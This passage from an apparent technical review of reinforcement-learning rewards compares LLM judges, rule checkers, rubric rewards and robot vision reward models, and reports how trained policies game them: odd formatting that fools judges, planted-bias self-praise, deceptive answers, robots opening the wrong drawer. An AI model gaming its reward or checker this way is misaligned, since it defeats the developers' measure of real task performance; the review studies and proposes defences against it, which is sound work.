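| True labels instead of a judge | – | – | – | 32% |

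More accurate judges tended to be hacked less deeply. Wang measured depth as the rise in accepted wrong answers divided by the largest possible rise. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between a judge's AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Depth still varied widely among judges of similar size, ending between 0.37 and 0.85 for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

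Short training runs on small models might fail with any reward, so training with true labels serves as a control. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were the reason that policy didn't improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 with true labels, which could be chance. We therefore can't conclude much from its flat accuracy under the best judge, although weak judges caused a collapse that true labels didn't.

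Accuracy during training overstated how much the policies improved. The policy samples its training answers with some randomness, and their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose by 0.23 in 50 steps when answers were sampled randomly, but by only 0.035, within the margin of error, when Wang had the policy always choose the most probable token. The policy had mainly become more consistent in giving answers it was already likely to give.

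Wang also tested whether hacking starts sooner when the policy is strong relative to the judge. But in one comparison planned in advance, the policy fooled its judge 3.5 times as quickly in the pairing where the judge had the larger capability lead. This suggests that the judge's own accuracy matters more than its lead over the policy. The evidence is inconclusive because there were only 12 pairings, and they shared policies and judges.

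These results come from models that are very small by current standards, 200 held-out problems, and two to four runs per pairing. The judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning. But the wrong answers they accepted were often ordinary solutions with a single error, such as a wrong sum in the last line, so a policy can exploit a judge without producing strange text.

### Rule-based and model-based answer checkers

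Showing the judge the correct answer should make its task much easier. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a rule-based checker on GSM8K with a judge that saw the reference answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored each solution's correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 policies with each reward, using the same method.

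| Training | 0.5 billion, rule | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, rule | 1.5 billion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

The rule worked far better than the judge in every case. When trained with the judge and no KL penalty, the larger policy learned to use odd formatting that caused the judge to make grading errors, and it almost stopped solving problems. Adding the penalty prevented most of that collapse. With the rule, however, the penalty reduced the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points, which helps explain why some teams omit it when they have a reliable checker.

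A much stronger model-based reward can perform as well as a rule-based one, and perhaps better. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to check each step of a solution, with written reasons, before giving a verdict. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on these verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward was for matching the true answer and 34.5% before reinforcement learning.

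The judge needed no human labels or true answers. Another language model checked each of 64,000 solutions 16 times, about a million checks in total, and the researchers took a majority vote on every step. An earlier project had collected 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems, so this method replaces a large amount of human labour with computation.

Rahman and colleagues' result is encouraging but less decisive than the averages suggest. On two of the six benchmarks, the 2024 and 2025 editions of a 30-problem competition, the advantage over true answers was one problem. A judge that wrote no reasons averaged 44.1%, almost the same as the rule. The reward was also partly rule-based, because it included fixed rules that rejected answers with extra text or more than one final result. As a control, the researchers tried rewards decided by a coin toss, which did not help.

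A step-checking judge might do better than a rule partly because it can reject a right answer reached through bad reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues used a small off-the-shelf model as the judge, while Rahman and colleagues used a specially trained model larger than the policy, so the two studies don't conflict.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two related checkers and found that policies exploited the more accurate one in more training runs, so high accuracy on ordinary solutions isn't enough to make a checker safe.

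Policies can also exploit a combination of rules that are each correct on their own. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, gave one point for a correct answer and another for a short one. Suppose careful work gets the right answer 60% of the time but always takes too long. It earns 0.6 points on average, while a short guess always earns the full point for length, so the policy learns to guess.

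Li and colleagues gave the point for brevity only when the answer was also correct. Under this scheme, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the brevity and correctness rewards were simply added. Its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a policy trained for correctness alone. The same precaution would make sense whenever a developer adds a judge's rating of style to a reliable checker.

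### Rubric rewards

Many tasks have no single right answer but do have identifiable requirements. A rubric lists these requirements for each prompt, and a judge decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of requirements met. Breaking a judgment into smaller ones makes it easier to inspect, but the judge can still make mistakes and the rubric can omit requirements.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to measure how quickly a policy would learn to exploit them. A 27-billion-parameter model scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever the answer contained a particular feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, blessings, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets,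 one of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers used the gap between the two rewards and the frequency of the feature in high-scoring answers to date the start of hacking, which ranged from step 68 to step 478. On the instruction data, the policy was exploiting the favoured words by step 116, the format by step 301 and self-praise by step 478.

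A bias was easier to find if its feature already tended to appear in good answers. Early in training on the instruction data, the odds of the favoured words appearing were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, the figure was 0.53. Learning to give better answers therefore made the favoured words more common but discouraged self-praise at first. Real biases towards length or confident wording could be especially hard to avoid for the same reason.

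Hacking also reduced performance on the intended tasks. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1 when the judge favoured self-praise. On an instruction benchmark, the scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. The policy trained on instructions with the biased judge scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 before training, so a test based on a language model's preferences would not have shown the damage.

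The planted biases make the cause of each failure clear, but the researchers chose how strong to make them, so the onset times don't predict how quickly a policy would exploit the weaker, overlapping biases of an ordinary judge. The reference score also came from a language model, which may have had biases of its own.

Better judges don't fix an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked its training judges against three frontier models from different families. Stronger training judges gave less credit for unmet criteria, but still gave some. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, even strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model.

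*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that required including something, such as a particular medical fact. The policy learned to meet more of these criteria by writing longer answers with more claims. It did worse on criteria that required leaving something out.

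A rubric author could add criteria for errors and unnecessary claims. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also recommends checking criteria with ordinary code where possible and, for the rest, showing the judge only the information it needs. This leaves the policy fewer judgments to exploit.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the rubric at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a template that satisfies the same criteria every time. If all criteria have equal weight, however, an answer's average reward over many random selections is the same as its reward under the full rubric. Any benefit must therefore come from how varying the criteria affects learning during training. The method also can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

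### Remedies during training

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point, whether or not the reward is wrong there. Ackermann and colleagues propose a penalty on rewards that change sharply in response to small changes in the policy. Their reasoning is that genuine quality usually changes gradually, so a high reward that depends on one precise piece of formatting is probably a mistake. In simplified form, the policy maximises

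$$J(\phi) - \gamma \lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla J$ measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes in the weights.

The researchers estimate the effect of this penalty because calculating it exactly would take a lot of computation. They compute the gradient, move the weights slightly in that direction, compute the gradient again on the same answers, and divide the difference by the size of the move. In one experiment, the estimate increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

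Ackermann and colleagues call the method gradient regularisation. On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached 67.8% accuracy with the method, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 1.9% with neither. The smaller policy reached 41.0%, 24.2% and 20.7%, respectively. The method also helped with the rule-based checker, raising accuracy to 75.7% for the larger policy and 56.2% for the smaller one. With gradient regularisation, accuracy was therefore still higher with the checker than with the judge, by about 8 points for the larger policy and 15 for the smaller one.

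The gains with conventional reward models varied more. Ackermann and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences and also used GPT-4.1-Nano to compare each policy's answers with reference answers.

| Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
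| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The researchers tuned each penalty separately for every model size, which makes the comparison with the KL penalty reasonably fair. They also stopped training early, so the table shows each method near its best, before prolonged over-optimisation.

A related method keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces its reference point with the current policy. On Reddit summaries, with a separate reward model as the gold standard, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made no real difference for another policy with 1.5 billion parameters (82.5% and 82.0%). In theory, several rounds lead to the same best policy as one round with a weaker penalty, because each round repeats the exponential reweighting described earlier. In the experiments, no fixed penalty worked as well, so the result evidently also depends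 on the path the policy takes during training.

Neither method can remove a broad, consistent bias. If a judge gives higher scores to all longer answers, small changes in the policy change the reward only slightly, so gradient regularisation, which penalises sharp changes in reward, does not correct the bias. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such errors, though they did not observe this.

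Ensembles are similarly limited because their members can share errors. An ensemble uses several reward models and gives a high reward only if they agree, for example by taking the lowest score. If three models each wrongly approve 10% of bad answers, all three approve only 0.1% of bad answers when their mistakes are independent, but they may all approve the same 10% if they learned the same bias from the same labels. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members shared systematic errors. Three judges from different developers could make more varied mistakes, but the Llama policy's deceptive answers succeeded with both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which suggests that even these can share a weakness.

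### The same labels for both kinds of reward

The fairest comparison would start with two identical policies, train one on a Bradley-Terry reward model and the other on a judge built from the same labels, and track both against an independent gold standard. None of the training experiments above does this. The experiment by Lee, Bai and colleagues comes closest. It favours the judge over the scalar model, but only indirectly, because they compared each policy with the one trained on their hybrid. Another language model made these comparisons, and such verdicts can favour deceptive responses.

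Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared summarisation policies that differed only in how PaLM 2 XS was used to provide the reward. In one setup, it scored every answer directly during training. In the other, it labelled the data used to train a reward model of the same size. Human raters preferred the policy trained on direct scores in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after correction for length. Because the reward model learned from PaLM 2 XS's labels, the experiment measures what is lost when a reward model copies a judge, not whether a judge makes better use of human labels.

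The reward model seems to have imitated PaLM 2 XS adequately. It agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, while PaLM 2 XS agreed with them on 62.7% of a different set, limited to pairs on which people had been confident. Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest that the reward model became outdated as the policy changed. Retraining it on fresh labels during training might have narrowed the gap, but the comparison didn't test this.

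## Experiments with visual rewards for robot manipulation

A real robot has no simulator to record how far a drawer is open and no answer key, so either a person watches each attempt or a model judges it from camera images. Generated reward code is harder to use because it usually needs the exact positions of objects. The main choice is therefore between a small classifier trained for one task and a large vision-language model that can judge many tasks.

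### A success classifier for one task

*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses a separate classifier for each of four insertion tasks, such as pushing a memory module into its slot. The classifier estimates the probability that the task is complete, and the reward is 1 if this probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. A threshold this high makes false positives rarer but can also exclude some real successes.

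The policy starts with 20 demonstrations, and an operator corrects it during training. The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts, though only the memory task had repeated training runs. The reward was only partly responsible, since an older control system with the same type of reward succeeded in 88% of attempts on the memory task and 85% on another. Still, the results show that a binary image-based reward can be precise enough for tight insertions when a person can intervene.

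Luo and colleagues trained a similar classifier on 384 labelled attempts, 91 of them successful, to judge whether a simulated robot has opened the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its input is a summary of the policy's camera features near the end of the attempt and how they differ from those at the start. The labels came from the simulator, but a person who took ten seconds per video could provide as many in just over an hour.

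Training a policy on this classifier raised its success rate by 15.8 percentage points, from 23.0%, and did not make it open the wrong drawer more often. Training on the drawer's true position raised success by 13.3 points, so for this one drawer, a few hundred labels were enough to match a perfect reward. However, 288 of the labelled attempts came from policies trained earlier in the project, including some trained on learned rewards, so the classifier's training data already included the kinds of mistakes that such training produces. The classifier also can't be used for other tasks, and the researchers trained separate ones for stacking cubes, on 456 and 2,536 labels.

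### RoboReward and its synthetic failures

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a single judge for many robots and tasks. It receives an instruction and a video of a whole attempt, and scores the attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose this scale after training judges to predict either success or progress on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the true success signal, but policies trained on predicted success did much worse. Continuous progress scores worked no better than five levels, which are easier for people to assign consistently.

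Public robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so a judge trained on them could learn to give a 5 every time. The researchers therefore created failed examples from successful ones in two ways. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Language models and vision-language models wrote the new instructions and filtered out unsuitable examples. The training data also include RoboArena, a collection of human-scored real attempts, many of which failed. The researchers used a total of 45,072 training episodes to fine-tune versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

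The RoboRewardBench benchmark has 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores, and none of its task descriptions appear in the training data. The table gives the average distance between a judge's score and the correct one, so lower is better.

| Judge | Overall | RoboArena (real attempts) | Other datasets (demonstrations and synthetic failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.660 |
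| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.801 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 | 1.036 |

Fine-tuning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's error by only 9% on RoboArena, compared with 26% on the other datasets. Part of the larger gain is probably due to the same procedure having produced the synthetic failures for both training and testing. The overall score gives each dataset equal weight, so RoboArena counts for only about a twentieth of the score even though it supplies 1,000 of the episodes.

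Removing the synthetic failures from the training data raised the 4-billion-parameter model's overall error from 0.845 to 1.450, well above its error before any fine-tuning. Without them, the model had probably learned to give most robot videos a 5. On RoboArena, however, the error barely changed (0.806 with the synthetic failures and 0.797 without them). Training on synthetic failures clearly helped the model recognise other synthetic failures. This benchmark can't show whether it also helps with real failures on robots outside RoboArena, because the other datasets contain no real failures.

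Accuracy also varies widely between robots. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model has the lowest overall error of the 22 judges tested, but its error on one dataset of two-armed tasks is 1.394. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranges from 0.37 on one dataset to 1.491 on another. A developer would need to test a judge on their own robot before relying on its average error.

### Policies trained with RoboReward

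In the simulated tasks, the accuracy of a reward model and the final performance of the policy had a correlation of 0.83. The reward models were all versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, including the original and copies saved at different stages of training on simulator labels. The correlation therefore shows that a half-trained reward model is worse than a fully trained one, but it is weaker evidence about how to choose between finished models from different developers. This also limits the comparison with chat assistants, where the link looks much weaker because Malik and colleagues saw no benefit from higher accuracy above a certain level.

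Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then trained policies on a real robot arm, on two tasks that were not in the judge's training data. They started with a policy learned from demonstrations and adjusted it with reinforcement learning over 6,000 steps. For the human reward, a person gave 1 point for each success and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
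| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%. The gap between RoboReward and human rewards could be due to chance on either task. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task is too large to be due to chance in the trials, although repeating the training might still give different results. The experiments did not include a policy trained with GPT-5 mini, the off-the-shelf judge closest to RoboReward on the benchmark, so we can't tell how much of RoboReward's advantage over Gemini required training on robot data.

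The human reward also took fairly little work. An episode lasts at most 70 steps, so 6,000 steps is at least 86 episodes, and a person has to be present to watch each one and give a yes-or-no judgement. For a single task, this could take less work than building a classifier, but it has to be repeated for every new task.

### How Robometer learns from failed attempts

Robots produce many failed attempts, but it is hard to label how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment. It is much easier to say that a failed attempt is worse than a successful one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use both kinds of information to train a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The training loss has three parts:

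$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

For the first part, the model predicts progress at each frame of a video. In a demonstration with $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. This assumes that the demonstrator makes steady progress, which is only roughly true. For the second part, the model receives two videos and predicts which one shows the task done better. For the third part, it learns to recognise when the task has succeeded.

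These comparisons don't need to be labelled by hand. Some pair a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task. Others pair videos of two different tasks, and the better video is the one that matches the instruction. The rest pair a demonstration with a version in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. The comparisons are used only to train the model. During reinforcement learning, the model evaluates one video at a time, and the reward comes from its progress and success predictions.

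The training set contains about a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. For testing, Liang and colleagues recorded 976 new videos at three institutions, with different scenes and camera angles and some robots absent from the training data. The table shows how each part of the training data contributed. The second column shows how steadily the predicted progress rises during successful videos, and the third shows Kendall's τ, a measure of how well the model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

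| Training | Progress during successful videos | Ranking of attempts, τ | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The second column hardly changes, so a test on successful videos alone would have missed the improvement. The 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model scores 0.50 for ranking. Robometer scores 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on its own larger dataset, so both the training method and the extra data seem to help. Pretraining matters even more, since a smaller network without a pretrained vision-language model scores only 0.01 after training on the same million recordings.

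Liang and colleagues also used the rewards to improve a general-purpose policy on a real robot. With Robometer, the policy's success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each result again comes from 20 trials, and the comparison used the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model instead of the larger one that did best on RoboReward's own benchmark.

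In a separate experiment on two unfamiliar simulated tasks, a policy trained on Robometer's rewards needed a quarter to a half as much practice as one trained on a sparse reward. The experiment used a smaller-scale version of Robometer, trained on about 3,600 simulated recordings, and the researchers chose tasks on which the sparse reward would eventually work too.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer had the same weakness as RoboReward. Luo and colleagues asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose top drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the top drawer further without opening the middle one far enough. The reward models evaluated camera images, and the simulator recorded which drawer had moved.

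Training with Robometer's reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training with a reward based on the drawer's true position raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. The table shows the resulting rates and the results on a physical robot. The "repaired" reward is explained below.

| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
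|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True drawer position | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, repaired | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have thought the training was working. The results are also unusually well replicated, with wrong-object failures rising in all eight Robometer runs from this starting policy and in all three RoboReward runs. For the hardware test, the researchers ran each type of policy 120 times on a real arm and cabinet, without further training. The difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the true reward was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0.

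Robometer's accuracy on the starting policy's attempts had also looked good. Its AUC for separating successes from failures was 0.850. But between successes and wrong-object failures, the AUC was only 0.539, which is close to guessing. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were attempts that mostly achieved very little, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUC of 0.914:

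$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUC would have been 0.76. A reward can therefore look reliable on a test set with many easy failures even when it can't detect the kind of failure that matters.

Light optimisation made outcomes with above-average rewards more common, as the theory of KL penalties predicts. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts, so training replaced low-scoring attempts with more of both. A stronger KL penalty would only slow this down, since wrong-object failures had already increased at the first checkpoint in the runs that the researchers followed over time.

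Stronger optimisation again led to over-optimisation. In a simpler experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered its movements. In one run, training on Robometer reduced successes from 12 of 64 attempts to 4 and increased wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. Training on an image-text similarity reward caused a similar collapse in some stacking runs.

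### A check before training, and a repair

The theory needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict failures before training. In a second task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. The researchers therefore predicted that training would favour the wrong cube only when the decoy was in that position.

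They were right in all three arrangements they tested. With a near-red decoy in the second position, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, that share fell from 18% to zero and the success rate rose above 80%. Testing only one arrangement could have made the same reward look either excellent or useless.

To run this check, a developer records the starting policy's attempts, labels their outcomes and scores each attempt with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The prediction held in all nine main studies, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run.

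Choosing the right comparison requires some judgement. For the drawer, it was with all attempts, but for stacking it was with correct stacks, because the policy was choosing between two cubes. The developer also has to know which failures to label, so a fault that nobody has thought of could still go unnoticed.

If the check finds a problem, researchers can use a simulator to fix the reward without labels. After each attempt, the software copies the final scene, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the images again. Robometer scores these edited images. If the robot opened only the top drawer, the new images show that drawer back in its original position, so the robot gets little credit. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts.

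With this repair, training on Robometer worked about as well as training on the drawer's true position, as the table shows. In the stacking arrangement where the original reward failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and the policy no longer stacked the wrong cube. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring drawers. The repair needs a simulator for training, but the resulting policy can run on a real robot.

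### Changing the instruction

The same researchers tested whether Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the drawer named in the instruction. They rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. With "open the middle drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.68 on average, and those that opened the top drawer scored 0.62. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher, averaging 0.75 against 0.60. Scores fell almost to zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup. Robometer could therefore distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. The larger RoboReward model made the same error.

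Training both models on videos with mismatched instructions did not solve the problem. Robometer's mismatched pairs come from different tasks, and a model can often detect the mismatch without distinguishing between similar objects. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on a different object in the same scene.

A paraphrase test would look for the opposite error, where a reward model scores the same video differently because the same task is worded differently. "Open the middle drawer" and "pull out the second drawer from the top" describe the same task on a three-drawer cabinet, so the video should get the same score with either instruction. The drawer experiment doesn't measure this, because its new instructions change the task. RoboReward's training procedure corrects spelling and grammar, which makes instructions more uniform but does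 not train the model to give equivalent wordings the same score.

The effect of paraphrasing the instruction would depend on how training uses the score. A new wording that adds 0.1 to every attempt's score would not affect group-relative training, but a system that ends an attempt as soon as the score passes a fixed threshold could start counting failures as successes. A developer could easily check for this by scoring the same recorded videos with several versions of the instruction.

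### Reward code from five demonstrations

A reward for one task can work in new surroundings if it uses only a small part of the image. Xu and colleagues use five demonstrations to learn reward code that depends on the movement of a few objects. Software first finds the relevant regions, such as the gripper, the object and the target, and tracks points on them in three dimensions. It expresses the points relative to the objects, so moving the camera should have little effect on the reward. A language model then writes the structure of a progress function, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the function's constants to fit the demonstrations. The search therefore needs no simulator state or training runs.

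The researchers tested the method on eight Meta-World tasks and on three tasks with a real robot arm: inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a light bulb. They report that it ranked attempts better than rewards based on vision-language models and made policies learn faster. The rewards for the real arm also worked without retraining when the objects, their positions or the camera angle changed. The method still generalises less broadly than RoboReward and Robometer are meant to, because each new task needs new demonstrations and code.

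The learned function serves only as a potential, so the robot still needs a separate success signal, which a task-specific classifier could supply. Tracking could also introduce errors. In a cabinet with identical drawers, software that matches objects by appearance could follow the wrong handle, and the code would then reward the wrong movement.

### Broad judges and precise rewards

Newer off-the-shelf judges perform closer to specially trained ones than earlier ones did. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model to estimate the probability that an attempt succeeded, using 52,598 episodes, some of them labelled by GPT-6 Astra and other models. Chen gave the same images to this model and to the version before fine-tuning, and compared their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures.

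| Test videos | Before training on robot data | After |
|---|---|---|
| A robot model included in the training data (268 episodes) | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Laboratories and robot setups not in the training data (459 episodes) | 79.4% | 78.2% |

Training on robot videos clearly helped with the familiar robot but not elsewhere. In unfamiliar settings, the AUC was 0.900 before training and 0.890 after, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra, without such training, scored 93.3% on the familiar robot from only four images per attempt. On two tasks missing from RoboJev's robot-specific training data, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and RoboJev 92.5%. Developers therefore have less reason to fine-tune a general judge than RoboRewardBench suggests, because the off-the-shelf judges in that benchmark are older. However, Chen did not train any policies with the judges in these experiments, so their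 resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

An accuracy of 78% would also be a serious problem at the start of training, when most attempts fail. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and a judge correctly classifies 78% of the successes and 78% of the failures. It would reward about 8 successes and 20 failures, so more than two thirds of the rewards would go to failures. At 95% accuracy, it would reward 9 or 10 successes and 4 or 5 failures. The average calibration error of RoboJev's probabilities also rose from 0.032 to 0.148 in unfamiliar settings, so a threshold chosen on one robot may work badly on another.

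Chen estimates that running the judge costs about $0.19 per 1,000 judgements, excluding video processing. At that rate, judging all 5,040 attempts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs would cost about a dollar. Checking whether the judge is right about the failures that the policy will learn to produce is more expensive.

If a robot will do one task many times, training a classifier on a few hundred labels is probably better than using a general reward model. In the drawer experiment, the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, and multiplying its score by Robometer's raised success by 15.5 points, so adding the general model did not help. For a robot that has to learn dozens of tasks, separate classifiers would require thousands of labels, and a general model becomes more attractive even if each policy is somewhat worse.

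A general reward model can also be fine-tuned into a more specialised one. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on about 11,000 recordings of successes and failures from 16 tasks, which raised its ranking score on those tasks from 0.44 to 0.80. The original vision-language model reached only 0.10 with the same fine-tuning. They didn't test how few recordings would be enough, so it is unclear whether a few hundred labels for a single task would give a developer the same benefit.

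## What developers report from training large models

A company that trains a general-purpose model needs rewards for mathematics, code, conversation, web search and many other tasks. Developers' technical reports and incident accounts describe the rewards they chose and some of the failures they encountered. These documents rarely compare two models that differ only in their reward, and each company decides which failures to publish. A reward that several companies use to train large models is clearly practical, but another might have worked better.

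### DeepSeek's rules for reasoning

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules to compute rewards wherever a rule could check the answer, because rules are hard to manipulate. A learned reward model scored the other answers, including creative writing. The reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each preference as well as the preference itself, which DeepSeek says reduces the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

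DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards to train reasoning in its next model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose reward was one point for a correct answer plus one point for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the rules scored about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

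DeepSeek says it left neural reward models out of this training because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. Christiano and colleagues could keep retraining their reward model for robots because it was a two-layer network, whereas DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness has the same architecture as R1.

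No rule can score answers to general questions or writing tasks, so DeepSeek trained two reward models that each output a single score. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. As in Constitutional AI, the preference labels came from a language model, in this case DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers. It trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scores the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer, while the helpfulness model scores only the final answer.

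DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In the example it published, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. That is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that people would have found the answers less helpful. The policy may also have lost some programming skill because it was training on other tasks. Limiting how long the policy trains on the reward doesn't correct the reward's errors.

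R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a term to the reward for the share of words in the target language. In a controlled test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training with this term kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept the term because people prefer readable reasoning.

### Kimi K2 as its own judge

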